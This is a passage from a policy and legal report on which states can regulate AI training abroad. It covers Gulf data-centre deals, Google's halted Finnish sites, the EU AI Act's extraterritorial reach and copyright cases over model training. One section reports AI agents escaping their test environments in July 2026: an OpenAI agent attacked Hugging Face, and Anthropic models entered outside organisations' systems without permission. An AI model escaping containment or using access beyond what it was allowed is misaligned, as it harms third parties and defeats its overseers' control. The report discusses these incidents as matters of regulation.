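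In their agreement, Microsoft and G42 promised to develop and deploy AI securely and responsibly, and to follow American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. They did not publish the full text, so these promises are known mostly from the companies' summaries.

Microsoft has said that it can impose financial penalties on G42 and take it to arbitration in London if G42 breaches their contract. The United States can therefore influence G42 without claiming jurisdiction over an Emirati company, because American officials can press Microsoft, which they regulate, to enforce the contract.

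The arrangement depends on Microsoft's willingness to act against G42, a company it has invested in and sells cloud services to. Arbitrators would decide only whether G42 broke its promises to Microsoft. They could award money, but could not set safety rules for a training run or send an inspector to one. The agreement concerns Microsoft's partnership with G42, so it does not obviously bind OpenAI or Oracle at Stargate UAE.

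### Whose law would govern training in Abu Dhabi

No published document specifies who may regulate AI training at the Abu Dhabi campus as a whole, so the ordinary grounds of jurisdiction apply together. The UAE may regulate the computation because it happens on Emirati territory. The United States may regulate OpenAI and Oracle as American companies and may enforce the conditions it attached to the chips.

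American and Emirati claims to jurisdiction could conflict. Suppose an Emirati court investigating a crime that involved a model ordered the operator to hand over the model's parameters, but the operator's American licence prohibited giving them to anyone outside an approved list. The operator could not obey both, and each government could punish it. The governments would probably negotiate a settlement, since each needs the other for the campus to work.

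States can settle the question of jurisdiction in advance by agreeing to create a data embassy, a facility where the host state gives up some of its usual powers in favour of another state. In 2017 Estonia signed such an agreement with Luxembourg so that it could keep copies of essential government records in a data centre there. If an invasion or a cyberattack disabled the servers in Estonia, the government could continue to work from the copies.

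The agreement makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search them without Estonia's consent. Luxembourg has promised not to use its enforcement powers there, but the ground remains part of Luxembourg, as it would with an ordinary embassy.

Some Gulf states have extended the idea to commercial customers. A 2018 Bahraini law allows a foreign customer's data in a Bahraini data centre to remain subject to the law of the customer's country. Saudi Arabia went further in April 2025 with a draft Global AI Hub Law. Under the draft, some data centres would be run under a foreign government's law, either by that government or by an operator working under an agreement with it. In another kind, a Saudi company would run the site, but a foreign state's law would govern the customer's content.

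The Estonian agreement covers government records and the Bahraini law covers data, but neither was written for AI training. The Saudi draft comes closest, but it was a proposal for consultation. No published agreement appears to give the Abu Dhabi campus this status or to place a frontier training run anywhere under a foreign state's law. A host state would have good reason to hesitate over such an agreement, because it would give up the power to inspect the machines while still supplying their electricity and bearing the local risks of an accident.

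(Finnish experts have proposed a "virtual embassy", which is something else. UDN's *芬蘭搶AI籌碼 專家籲用地換研發投資、小國共組安全算力*, a Taiwanese news report on their work, describes an ambassador without a fixed post who would deal directly with the large AI, chip and cloud companies. The plan involves no protected building.)

### The drone strikes of March 2026

In March 2026, Iranian drones targeted three Amazon Web Services cloud data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, hitting two and narrowly missing the third, according to an opinion article in The Jakarta Post. The article calls this the first time that a commercial data centre had been a military target. It does not suggest that anyone was training a frontier model at these sites.

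Iran's attack on Amazon's buildings was not an attempt to regulate the company. Iran was not the host, home, supplier or market state, and it needed no legal connection with the buildings to attack them. An American export licence can determine who uses a chip in the Gulf, but it cannot protect the chip from a drone. A data embassy would have the same weakness, because its inviolability is a promise by the host state and does not bind an attacker that never signed the agreement. Physical protection depends on the host state's air defences and any allies willing to help.

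A long training run is particularly exposed to such an attack because it depends on a single known site until it ends. Developers save copies of the parameters at intervals, so a strike need not destroy all the work, but they would need a second cluster of similar size to continue from the last copy. The Finnish experts recommended putting some data centres underground, drawing on the country's experience with more than 50,000 civil defence shelters. They also recommended forming a working group on secure computing with other exposed states.

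### Google's plan for Finland

On 9 September 2026 Google (2026) announced that it would invest at least 13 billion euros in Finland during 2027 and 2028, its largest single investment in Europe. The money is for data centres and supporting infrastructure in Hamina, Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala. Google has operated in Hamina for more than 15 years, in a former paper mill cooled with seawater.

Google also agreed to buy electricity from the Loviisa nuclear plant for 22 years, so that the plant's owner, Fortum, could afford to keep it running beyond 2030. Loviisa provides about 10 per cent of Finland's electricity. The Tribune reports that Google is due to take half of the plant's output from 2030 to 2049.

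Google says the new sites will power services such as Gemini (its AI model and assistant), Search, Maps and YouTube, and support "AI development" in Finland and Europe. That phrase could include training, but it could equally describe Finnish companies building products on Google's cloud. The announcement mentions no training run, so it does not show that Google plans to train a frontier model in Finland. The dispute that followed is therefore about where American companies may build computing capacity, some of which could later be used for training.

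On 14 September, Trump wrote on social media that Google was going to Finland because it found permits too difficult to get in the United States, and that he wanted the company to "change their thinking". Google had said it chose its sites because the north of Finland had spare grid capacity close to carbon-free power stations, and the grid operator, Fingrid, agreed that it did. Both accounts may be true, since a company that cannot get a permit or a grid connection at home has more reason to value one elsewhere.

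Finland's leaders responded the next day without raising any question of jurisdiction. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo told reporters that he was not "very worried" and saw no possibility that Google would withdraw, because it had large contracts and commitments. He took Trump's remark as a message to a domestic audience (Suopanki, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*, 2026). President Alexander Stubb told AFP that the investment was good for relations between Finland and the United States (Kaleva, *Googlen Suomen-investoinnit ovat hyväksi Suomen ja USA:n suhteelle, sanoo Stubb AFP:lle*, 2026). At that point Trump had expressed only displeasure and had not mentioned a tax.

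### The Finnish order to stop work

Finland's government was the first to stop any of the work. On 6 October the Finnish Supervisory Agency ordered Tuike Finland, the company through which Google was developing the sites, to suspend work at Muhos and Kajaani. Tuike had cleared about 330 hectares of forest at Muhos and just under 200 at Kajaani before the legally required environmental impact assessments were complete, according to UNN's *Google was ordered to halt the construction of data centers in Finland*.

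An assessment is supposed to compare alternatives before a developer changes the land. The agency's head of environment, Tommi Muilu, said the work altered the environment in ways the assessment was supposed to identify. Tuike had to stop felling trees, digging, quarrying and building site roads immediately, and by 23 October at the latest. It could continue planning, measurements and other work whose effects were minor and easy to reverse. Qazinform's *Finland orders Google unit to halt work at 2 planned data centers* reports that the agency preferred voluntary compliance but could impose a conditional fine, which a company pays only if it disobeys.

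Google admitted that it had "fallen short of our own high standards" but said it had acted in good faith under Finland's forestry law. Sari Multala, the environment minister, had called the investment "very welcome" in Google's September announcement. She later told the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* that all companies operating in Finland must comply with the law and that this had not happened, according to TradingPedia's *Finland Halts Google Data Center Work for Eco Review* (2026).

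Police opened a criminal investigation into whether the work at Muhos broke the water act and damaged the environment. ChannelNews reports that police planned an update in December 2026 and expected the inquiry to continue into 2027, and that the company would be fined if convicted.

The agency's order exercised ordinary territorial jurisdiction. The owner's nationality and the connection to AI were irrelevant, and the same law would have applied to a factory. The order also shows that a host state can delay a project long before any chips arrive, if its officials are willing to act against an investor its ministers have courted. A missing assessment held up two of Google's four sites in Finland within a month of the announcement, although Trump had described Finland as the place with easier permits.

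Journal de l'Économie's *Finlande, un chantier de data center Google suspendu après l’abattage illégal* claims that all four sites had been idle since September. That conflicts with the October order, which named only Muhos and Kajaani. The article also reports that Orpo's government was considering heavy sanctions and a bill to put data centres last in line for electricity, with parliamentary elections about six months away.

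On 29 October the Finnish government proposed a national register of data centres with a power demand of at least 0.5 megawatts. Operators would have to report each site's location, ownership, capacity and intended use, and who controls it. This would give Finland some of the information that Malaysia lacked when the United States asked about Chinese tenants. But *Finland Proposes New Data Center Register* (2026), by the law firm Hannes Snellman, explains that the agency keeping the register could not inspect a data centre, suspend its operation or block a project. Finnish officials would still have more power over a project under environmental law than under the proposed data centre law.

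More than 96,000 Finns signed a citizens' initiative for closer monitoring of data centres and a special levy on them, according to UA.News' *Finland’s regulator halts Google’s preparatory work for data centers*. The experts who reported to the foreign ministry wanted Finland to award scarce sites and grid connections to the companies that promised the most research in the country, and advised against attracting companies with cheap electricity.

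### The threat of a "tremendous tax"

Trump returned to the subject on 20 November, at a press conference after a summit in Shenzhen. He first said the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, but then said of companies that did so, "they can, but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them", according to the longer quotation in Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions*. He gave no rate or starting date, and The Korea Times' *Trump vows 'tremendous tax' for US firms building data centers* notes that he had not yet told his officials about the plan.

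Reports disagree about whether Trump was targeting Google. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) says he mentioned overseas construction without naming Google as a target. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* cites a BBC account that he singled out the Finnish investment and said his administration was "not allowing that to happen".

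The US Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, so a president can impose a tax only where a statute delegates that power, and Trump named no statute. IBTimes UK also explains that a tariff is a poor fit because tariffs apply to imported goods, and a building in Finland is not an import merely because an American company owns it. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a president to restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, does not authorise tariffs.

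The main legal routes would each meet a different obstacle.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on companies that build data centres abroad | Congress | Democrats control both chambers from January 2027 |
| Tariff under emergency powers | President | The Supreme Court's ruling, and the absence of an import |
| Tax on chips sent to foreign data centres | Congress | The Constitution forbids taxes on exports |
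| Ban on the investment under emergency powers | President | The law requires an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, and Finland is an American ally in NATO |
| Licence requirement for chips sent to Finland | Commerce Department | This would raise no revenue, and the department would need a security or foreign policy reason |

The licence requirement looks the easiest to adopt, because the Commerce Department already imposes similar ones for other countries. The United States would be using its position as the chips' supplier to achieve what it could not easily achieve as the companies' home state. However, the requirement would not be a tax, and it would also affect Finnish companies that buy American chips unless the department limited it to American-owned sites.

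A tax passed by Congress would be easier to defend under international law. Alphabet, Google's parent, is an American company, and the nationality principle allows the United States to tax its own companies on their activities abroad, as it already does with some of their foreign profits. Finland may decide whether to admit Google's data centres, but this gives it no general right to the investment. The American claim to jurisdiction would be stronger here than over rented chips in Johor.

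Trump's main security argument was that China would otherwise take over the capacity. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that he offered no specific evidence that a blanket ban would keep advanced computing from China. The Commerce Department's remote access rule, issued four days before he spoke, already restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, so a tax on building in Finland would add little protection.

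Taken literally, the threat would also cover American companies in Abu Dhabi, whose campus Trump himself had launched. He did not say which projects he meant. A tax on companies that "build" abroad might spare Stargate UAE, since G42 builds it and the Americans operate it, but apply to Google, which is building for itself in Finland. Google could then try to avoid the tax by renting from a Finnish builder, and Congress would have to decide whether to tax ownership, construction or use.

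Building in the United States has also become harder. Voters favoured limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by 20 November, according to Ballotpedia figures cited by IBTimes UK. Trump urged communities to demand money from the companies instead of rejecting them.

By 22 November he had still named no rate, timetable or legal power. On 2 December Google announced a new 17 billion dollar data centre campus in the US state of Georgia, having promised the same amount in November for its first data centre in Wyoming. Khaleej Times' *Google to invest $17 billion in new Georgia data center campus* (2026) reports both investments without linking either to the threat. The investments are weak evidence that the threat worked, because companies plan sites this large well in advance and Google can build in both countries.

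## The European Union's rules for models trained outside Europe

The European Union claims authority over foreign training runs as a market state, by setting conditions for anyone who offers a finished model to Europeans. Finland, by contrast, could stop Google's work because the sites were on Finnish soil. The Union set its conditions in the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

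### How a sale brings a training run under European law

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is established. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Placing on the market means supplying the model in the Union for the first time in the course of business, and a free release counts. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore covered despite their American headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

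In the hypothetical Johor run, the developer from Shanghai would have no obligations to the Commission under these rules while it served only customers in Asia. Once it offered the model in Europe, it would need records of the training run, which had ended months earlier in Malaysia. The same would be true if the run had taken place in Texas.

Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that trains a model abroad and uses it only for internal research may never have to meet the duties for providers. The Act therefore gives the Commission no general power to license a training run or to stop one in progress.

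### Duties about the model and duties about its training

Articles 53 and 55 contain the main duties. Article 53 covers all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Some of these duties concern only the product, while others affect how the developer trains the model.

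| Provision | What the developer must do | Effect on a training run abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Document the model, including training methods, the origin of the data, compute and energy use | The developer must keep records, but may choose its methods |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Inform companies that build products on the model | Almost none |
| Article 53(1)(c) | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | May rule out some training data |
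| Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the training content | Exposes the choice of data to outsiders |
| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks | Small, unless the results lead to retraining |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development | May change training methods and safeguards |
| Article 55(1)(c) | Report serious incidents | None directly |
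| Article 55(1)(d) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | May require security measures in a foreign data centre |

The public summary must name the main data collections and describe the other sources, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The summary need not list every document.

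Article 51 presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers. If the 20,000 accelerators in Johor were H100s and achieved 40 per cent of that peak, a plausible rate for a large run, the time to reach the threshold would be:

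10^25 ÷ (20,000 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

After three months, the run would have used about six times as much computation as the threshold. The American rule on remote access counts the capacity of the chips a customer may use, whereas the European rule counts the computation used to train the model, regardless of who owned the chips. Wang and colleagues argue that regulators like such technical measures because they are easy to define, but that the measures are often poor proxies for harm.

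Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or of learning that it will. According to Recital 112, in the Act's preamble, developers plan their computing in advance and can know before training ends that a model will meet the condition. The notification duty is the closest the Act comes to regulating a training run in progress. It fits awkwardly with the exclusion for development, and a developer that has not yet decided to sell in Europe could reasonably say it has nothing to notify.

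The copyright duty can affect training more deeply. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved its rights, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. Recital 106 applies the duty to every provider on the Union market, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" took place. Its stated reason is that a developer should not gain a competitive advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright standards elsewhere.

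If a French newspaper reserves its rights and a developer copies its articles onto servers in Seattle, the developer's duties depend on how Article 53 is read. On a narrow reading, the developer's policy for complying with EU copyright law hardly needs to address copying in the United States, where that law does not normally apply. On the broad reading in recital 106, the developer must leave the newspaper's articles out or keep the model off the European market. Recitals help to interpret a law but cannot add duties to it, so the broad reading holds only if the wording of Article 53 supports it. Courts must separately decide where the copying occurred and whose copyright it infringed. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, checks the policy but does not rule on individual works.

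Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a non-EU provider must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years after the model reaches the market, and responds to requests from the AI Office. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk.

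### Market regulation or control abroad?

The legal scholar Joanne Scott defended such rules in *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014), ten years before the AI Act. She distinguished rules that need no territorial link from "territorial extension", where conduct inside the Union triggers the law but officials also consider conduct abroad. The AI Act is an example of territorial extension, because selling a model in Europe triggers it. The Union already regulates medicines this way, requiring foreign factories that supply the European market to follow good manufacturing practice.

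The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2011, in a case brought by American airlines. The EU had required airlines using its airports to hold emission permits for whole flights, including the parts over the ocean and other countries. The court found that landing or taking off in the EU was a sufficient link to justify this. But the United States, China and others objected so strongly that the EU soon limited the scheme to flights within Europe.

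*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the AI Act's effect on training data as "extraterritorial reach". In its example, OpenAI would lose access to the European market if it trained on a pirate website operated in Ukraine. The paper overstates the rule by treating the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, as binding on every company. But it is right that refusing a company access to a market of about 450 million people can change what the company does in a third country, even if the refusal happens in Europe.

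US Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

The EU's requirements for documentation and safety testing are the easiest to defend as ordinary market regulation, because they help the Commission judge what Europeans are about to use. The copyright requirement is harder to defend this way. A model trained on the French newspaper's articles may be just as safe as one trained without them, so the rule protects publishers and competitors more than users. States sometimes ban products because of how they were made, and the EU has passed a law to do this for goods linked to deforestation. But such a rule still constrains how foreign producers work at home, even though the product is later sold in Europe.

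### The first requests for information

The Commission alone enforces these duties, through the AI Office. By contrast, a national regulator usually leads in cross-border cases under the GDPR, the Union's data protection law. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92. If it finds serious problems, it can restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn. It can also impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

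The European Commission used the first of these powers, the power to request information, within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on the 26th. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the AI Office, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". A provider of a general-purpose model still risks a fine if it ignores a request under Article 91. Mondaq's lawyers describe a kind of simple request that companies may ignore, but it concerns AI systems, the products built on models.

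The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than thirty companies, but did not name them or their countries, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty companies had received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

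The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that they included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape. According to Mondaq's lawyers, the other group had not published the required training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The lawyers put that group alone at more than thirty companies, but this figure is probably the total for both groups.

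The Commission has also set up channels for whistleblowers and complaints, and by September it was building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, met on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. No fine or restriction under the new powers had become public by early December.

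### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Two incidents made the safety requests urgent. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin.

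Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions and Euronews' observation that the attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU.

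In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Commission can enforce the AI Act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer's loss of control affects the internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, disagree, saying the rules do not cover research, testing or development. They want the Union to close that gap.

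Scannell and the parliamentarians have the better reading for a model that has never been on sale. Article 2 excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and a model can have an effect in Europe without being sold there. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so a model's accidental escape fits it poorly.

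The Commission has a stronger case if the developer was testing a model that Europeans could already use, because the exclusion covers only activity before release. The Commission declined to tell journalists which versions were available in the EU, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission can also question OpenAI and Anthropic about the security of other models they sell in Europe. It therefore did not need to win the argument about escapes before sending its requests, though it might need to before fining a developer for an escape.

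### A developer with no assets in Europe

Member state courts can enforce a Commission fine. If the developer has no office, bank account or other property in the Union, those courts have nothing to seize, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments. The authorised representative gives the Commission a contact in the Union, but fines under Article 101 fall on the provider rather than the representative.

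The Commission's stronger tool is its power to limit access to the European market. Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. If it ordered a developer to stop offering a model in Europe, European companies that had built products on that model would probably look for another supplier. Such an order would hurt a company that earns money from European subscriptions, but it would have much less effect on a developer that gives its parameters away, since nobody can recall the copies already on European computers.

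Getting evidence is also difficult. Under Article 92 the Commission can evaluate a model over a network connection or ask for further technical access, including to source code, so it doesn't have to send inspectors to a foreign data centre. But the developer's home state may interfere. The New Indian Express reports that American export control orders delayed the Union's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model by months, and quotes an official who admitted that it could happen again. The Union had a legal right to examine the model as a condition of sale, but the United States could still delay access by controlling what an American company sent abroad.

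### American threats and European caution

The wider dispute with the United States over digital rules affects how far the Commission is willing to go. In a joint statement on trade on 21 August 2025, the US and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission maintained that its digital laws were not part of the deal. Four days later, Trump threatened additional tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. A Commission spokeswoman replied that the Union had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its own territory.

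The conflict grew in December 2025, after the Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming the French AI developer Mistral among others. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped shape the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States. The Commission kept enforcing those laws, and in July 2026 it fined Google a total of 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large platforms, as etailment reports.

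None of these disputes was about training, but Washington could respond in the same way to a large fine under the AI Act. The Supreme Court has since ruled out tariffs under the emergency powers law, but the president can still impose them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 after an investigation into unfair foreign practices. The threat to withhold chips may be more serious, because European developers and data centres depend on them, and Washington could carry it out if the EU closed its market to a model.

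In an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, an EU official conceded that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends on their technology. Benifei is more worried about staffing, because the AI Office employs only around 125 people.

The Union softened parts of the AI Act in 2026, postponing its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission justified the amendments by citing practical problems revealed by consultations in 2025. The Union kept August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, which suggests that American pressure had not persuaded it to abandon the rules most relevant to frontier training.

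Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has proposed talks with the main AI developers about pacing the technology's growth. She argues that the Act enables Europe to shape global rules. However, an agreement with a company such as OpenAI could not settle what the US government will accept.

### The Brussels effect and its limits for training

Von der Leyen's claim relies on what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she explains why companies often apply European standards worldwide even though European law requires them only for sales in Europe. She gives five conditions for this: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, strict rules, a target that cannot easily move out of the rules' reach, and a product that is hard to split into a European and a foreign version. Other governments may later copy the European law, often because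 companies that already comply want their competitors to do the same.

Training meets some of these conditions. The European market is large, and a developer cannot avoid the rules by moving its data centre, because its European customers stay where they are. The EU's capacity to enforce the rules is more doubtful, because the AI Office is small and the Commission is cautious. The Act is also less strict about training methods than about disclosure, so it may produce few training practices for the rest of the world to adopt.

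The last condition matters most for training because removing a newspaper's articles from a finished model is expensive. To offer Europeans a model trained without those articles and everyone else a model trained with them, a developer would have to pay for two large training runs. By contrast, it can easily write a report only for regulators in Brussels or turn on extra safeguards only for European users.

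A developer can apply the European copyright rule to a single worldwide model, train a separate model for Europe, or leave the European market, and the choice depends on which costs least. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first option would cost 200 million dollars in lost quality and licence fees, the second 500 million for another training run, and the third a billion in lost profit. The developer would apply the European rule everywhere. If the cost of doing so rose to 600 million, it would train two models. If European profits were then only 300 million, it would leave. The rule's effect outside Europe therefore depends on how much the rule costs developers as well as on the size of the European market.

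Developers can realistically choose to keep a model out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld new multimodal models (which process images as well as text) from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Developers can also release a model elsewhere first and in the EU later, which gives them time to complete the paperwork without changing how they train.

Virkkunen expects the effect to spread to governments as well. She told reporters that countries unwilling to regulate AI would soon return to the idea, because serious incidents were likely without safeguards. Early evidence from companies is mixed. Some large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Code of Practice, but Meta refused. A year after the duty to publish a training summary took effect, the AI Office still had to write to roughly twenty companies about their data and copyright practices.

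## Copyright courts and the place of training

A copyright owner who objects to how a developer trained a model can sue without waiting for the AI Office. The owner has to show that somebody copied a protected work in a country whose law forbids it, which requires evidence of where the computers were. Courts in London, Munich and Luxembourg have dealt with such claims since November 2025, but none has decided whether a training run abroad was lawful.

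### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the English High Court in January 2023. Stability, which is incorporated in England, distributes Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Getty alleged that Stability had taken millions of photographs from Getty's websites to train the model, that some of the generated pictures infringed its copyright, and that Stability had infringed its rights in its picture database. It also sued over generated pictures that carried its watermark, and argued that the model itself was an unlawful import.

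In July 2023 Stability asked the court to throw out Getty's claim about training, but the court let it go to trial. Getty dropped the claim in June 2025, after the witnesses had testified and shortly before closing submissions. The judge, Joanna Smith (2025), records in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* that Getty by then accepted it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom.

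Stable Diffusion grew out of research at two German universities, in Munich and Heidelberg. Stability gave two of the researchers remote access to an Amazon Web Services computing cluster outside the United Kingdom. The list of training images came from LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg. It contained web addresses and captions but no pictures, so somebody had to download the pictures for the training run. According to Stability, the cluster saved each picture to Amazon's storage and then made temporary copies in the memory of the processors that trained the model. Getty's claim depended on where those copies were made.

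Smith made no finding on where the training took place. Stability had always maintained that it took place abroad but did not ask for a declaration, so she did not have to decide. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* puts the training "likely in the US", but that is the law firm's wording, not the court's. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith (2025) formally dismissed the dropped claims on 16 December and had the order record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them.

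Stability AI is an English company, so the nationality principle would probably have allowed the United Kingdom to regulate how it trains its models abroad. But UK copyright law covers only acts in the United Kingdom, whoever performs them, so Stability's place of incorporation didn't help Getty.

### Why the imported model was not an "infringing copy"

Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on the import provisions of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. A business infringes copyright if it imports or distributes an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can qualify if making it in the United Kingdom would have been an infringement. This rule prevents a publisher from printing pirated books abroad and shipping them in. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met the same test because Stability could not lawfully have trained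 it in the United Kingdom without a licence.

Smith accepted much of this. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Getty Images v Stability AI Part II*, she held that an "article" can be intangible, partly because the Act defines copying to include electronic storage "in any medium". Paul, Weiss add that she treated UK downloads of the model as imports and would have found that Stability had the necessary knowledge. Getty lost because she held that the model was not a copy.

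During training, the computers add random noise to a compressed version of each picture and adjust the model's parameters so that the model predicts the noise better. Any one picture has only a small influence on the result. According to expert evidence, the parameters of the first versions fit into a 3.44-gigabyte file, while a dataset used to train them took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much. Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs, but argued that the copying done in making the model was enough.

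Getty pointed to *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy although it held the copied data for only a fraction of a second. To count as an infringing copy, a model must also have contained a copy at some point, according to a note on the judgment by the European Audiovisual Observatory, and Smith found that Stable Diffusion never had. A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* concludes that a model trained abroad is not exposed to UK copyright law on deployment if it neither stores nor reproduces protected works.

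That condition matters because both sides' experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can memorise some training images and produce nearly identical ones. Getty had no evidence that this had happened to any photograph in the case, but a copyright owner with such evidence might win.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", calling it a novel point on which reasonable lawyers may differ. HLC's litigation tracker lists the appeal as pending.

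### GEMA v OpenAI

On 11 November 2025, a week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Users could get large parts of the lyrics from ChatGPT by asking for them, and the court concluded that the models had memorised them. It held that a model's parameters contain a copy of a text if a short prompt can retrieve it, even if they store the text only as numerical probabilities. The EU's copyright directive of 2001 protects authors against reproduction "by any means and in any form", which is broad enough to support this reading.

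OpenAI relied on the EU exception for text and data mining. The court thought the exception could cover copies made to prepare training data, but not a lasting copy in the finished model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rather than the users who asked for them. The judgment was open to appeal.

Because the infringement was in the finished models and their answers, the court could apply German law without deciding where OpenAI had trained the models. Such a claim still needs a link to Germany, which can be a server there that holds the model or an answer that a user reads there.

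The London and Munich judgments conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA showed that the models had memorised its members' lyrics, whereas Getty made no such claim about its photographs. This difference is technically plausible, because the experts in London thought duplicates in the training data were probably the main cause of memorisation, and a famous song's lyrics appear on many web pages.

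### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI at the EU's Court of Justice began when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google Ireland. Google's chatbot, Gemini, had summarised an article from a website run by the publisher about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Like Company said that Google had trained Gemini on its articles and repeated them in answers. Google denied infringement and argued, among other things, that it had not reproduced the article in Hungary, according to the Greek news site Dnews.

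Mondaq's *CJEU To Rule On AI Chatbots And Copyright In Landmark Case* sets out four questions that a Hungarian court referred to the Court of Justice in April 2025. Two are about whether training reproduces the works a model learns from and, if so, whether the text and data mining exception permits this. The other two are about whether a chatbot's answer that repeats part of an article communicates the article to the public, and whether such an answer counts as reproduction by the provider.

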